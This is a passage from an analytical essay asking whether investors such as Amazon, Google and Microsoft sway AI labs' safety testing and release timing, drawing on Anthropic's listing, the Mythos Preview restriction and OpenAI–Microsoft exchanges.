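The position also predates the prospectus. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy to separate the steps it would take alone from those it thought all labs should take together. It argued that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace. Someone with no financial stake in Anthropic could accept that argument. The prospectus therefore doesn't show that Amazon or Google changed Anthropic's policy, although the policy was convenient for a company that would later seek $93.5 billion from the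 public.

### Whether paper gains give investors a motive

Amazon reports a gain when Anthropic's valuation rises, so it might oppose anything that slows the rise. The strength of this motive depends on how investors interpret a delayed release.

If Anthropic postponed a model by three months for more tests and lost $3 billion of sales, the lost sales alone would lower the value of a $1.5 trillion company by about 0.2%, and Amazon's stake would lose roughly $0.3 billion. But if investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and its shares fell 10%, Amazon would have to book a loss of about $16 billion, roughly fifty times as much.

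By the same arithmetic, Amazon has a reason to want careful testing. A serious accident involving Claude could cut Anthropic's share price by much more than 10%, and Amazon would have to report that loss too. An investor that expects to sell soon might prefer speed, because it would bear less of the cost of an accident than one that plans to hold its shares for ten years.

Before the listing, the gains depended on funding rounds, which created a different incentive. An investor that wanted a gain in its second-quarter results needed the round to close by June at a high price, so it might have wanted an impressive model on sale by May. Anthropic instead withheld Mythos Preview from the public about seven weeks before it announced the May round, and the price per share still more than doubled. The restriction may even have helped raise the price by drawing attention to how capable the model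 was.

In 2023 Microsoft's accounts showed losses on its OpenAI stake, so it can't have fought for Altman's return to protect a reported gain. Its executives instead wrote and testified about access to technology, cloud sales and losing researchers to competitors. In 2019 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud.

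No public document shows an investor opposing a safety test or a delay in order to protect a gain on its shares. Investors have that motive, and it has grown as their stakes have grown, but they would have had strong commercial reasons to prefer fast releases even if accounting rules had kept every gain out of profit.

### Too little power, or no need to ask

In these episodes, investors rarely put open pressure on a lab over a safety decision. Either they have little power over such decisions, or the labs anticipate what investors want and act on it without being asked.

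In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, OpenAI's Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Murati testified that in 2022 he told employees that Nadella and Scott required $100 million of revenue to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. In notes from the time, Murati called this the company's most-cited goal that year. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business for large companies.

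The revenue target probably passes the test for influence, because a backer with no opinion would not have set one and OpenAI would presumably have put less effort into sales that year. The evidence is secondhand, though, since Murati was reporting Altman's account of what Microsoft's executives had said. A chief executive who wants staff to sell more may also have a reason to attribute the pressure to an investor.

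The launch of ChatGPT's paid version is a weaker example. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when it would start. Altman said he hoped for the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had "any preference". Nadella answered that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched the subscription on February 1, slightly later than planned because of legal issues. Altman had chosen the date before Nadella gave an opinion, which did not speed up the launch. Altman did offer an investor a say over timing that no contract required, but the decision concerned charging for a product already in use, and nobody was proposing to skip a safety test.

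These examples support the idea that OpenAI anticipated pressure from Microsoft on commercial matters between 2021 and 2023, when Microsoft was its main source of money and computing. They don't show that OpenAI shortened its tests to please Microsoft. In the disputes over GPT-4 in India and over Bing, OpenAI reportedly advised caution and Microsoft ignored it, which suggests that OpenAI didn't simply give Microsoft whatever it wanted.

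Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon and its restricted release of Mythos are more consistent with its investors having little power over such decisions. Amazon and Google can't elect a director at Anthropic, and regulators found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. However, nobody has published Anthropic's emails with Amazon, so they could include an exchange like the one between Altman and Nadella.

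A simpler explanation than either of these is that labs want to release models quickly for their own reasons. They fear falling behind, their employees own shares, and they have large bills to pay. If a lab would choose a June release with or without its investor, the investor has no reason to ask for one and the lab has nothing to anticipate. Silence would then be expected no matter who would win a disagreement.

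The most useful evidence would therefore come from cases where the investor's and the lab's interests differ. Google owns part of Anthropic but also sells Gemini. If it wanted a new version of Claude to come out a few weeks after a new Gemini, that would go against Anthropic's interest. It would be strong evidence of Google's power if Anthropic delayed a release for no technical reason just after talking with Google, and evidence against it if Anthropic launched on the planned date after Google had asked for a delay.

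Anthropic's listing allows another comparison, because the lab depended heavily on its investors' money in 2025 and hardly at all by the end of 2026. If it had been hurrying to please Amazon and Google, it should now spend longer on testing, relative to its competitors, than it did before. The listing should make little difference if the two companies never had much power over it. The comparison will be imperfect because Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who can react to a delay within minutes by selling.

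Internal documents could settle more directly whether investors influence release decisions, because memos recommending a release date usually give reasons. If the labs anticipate their investors' wishes, some of those memos should mention an investor's sales target, product launch or next payment. If the investors have little power, the memos should instead discuss test results, competitors and available chips, and any investor complaints should come after the decision and not change it.
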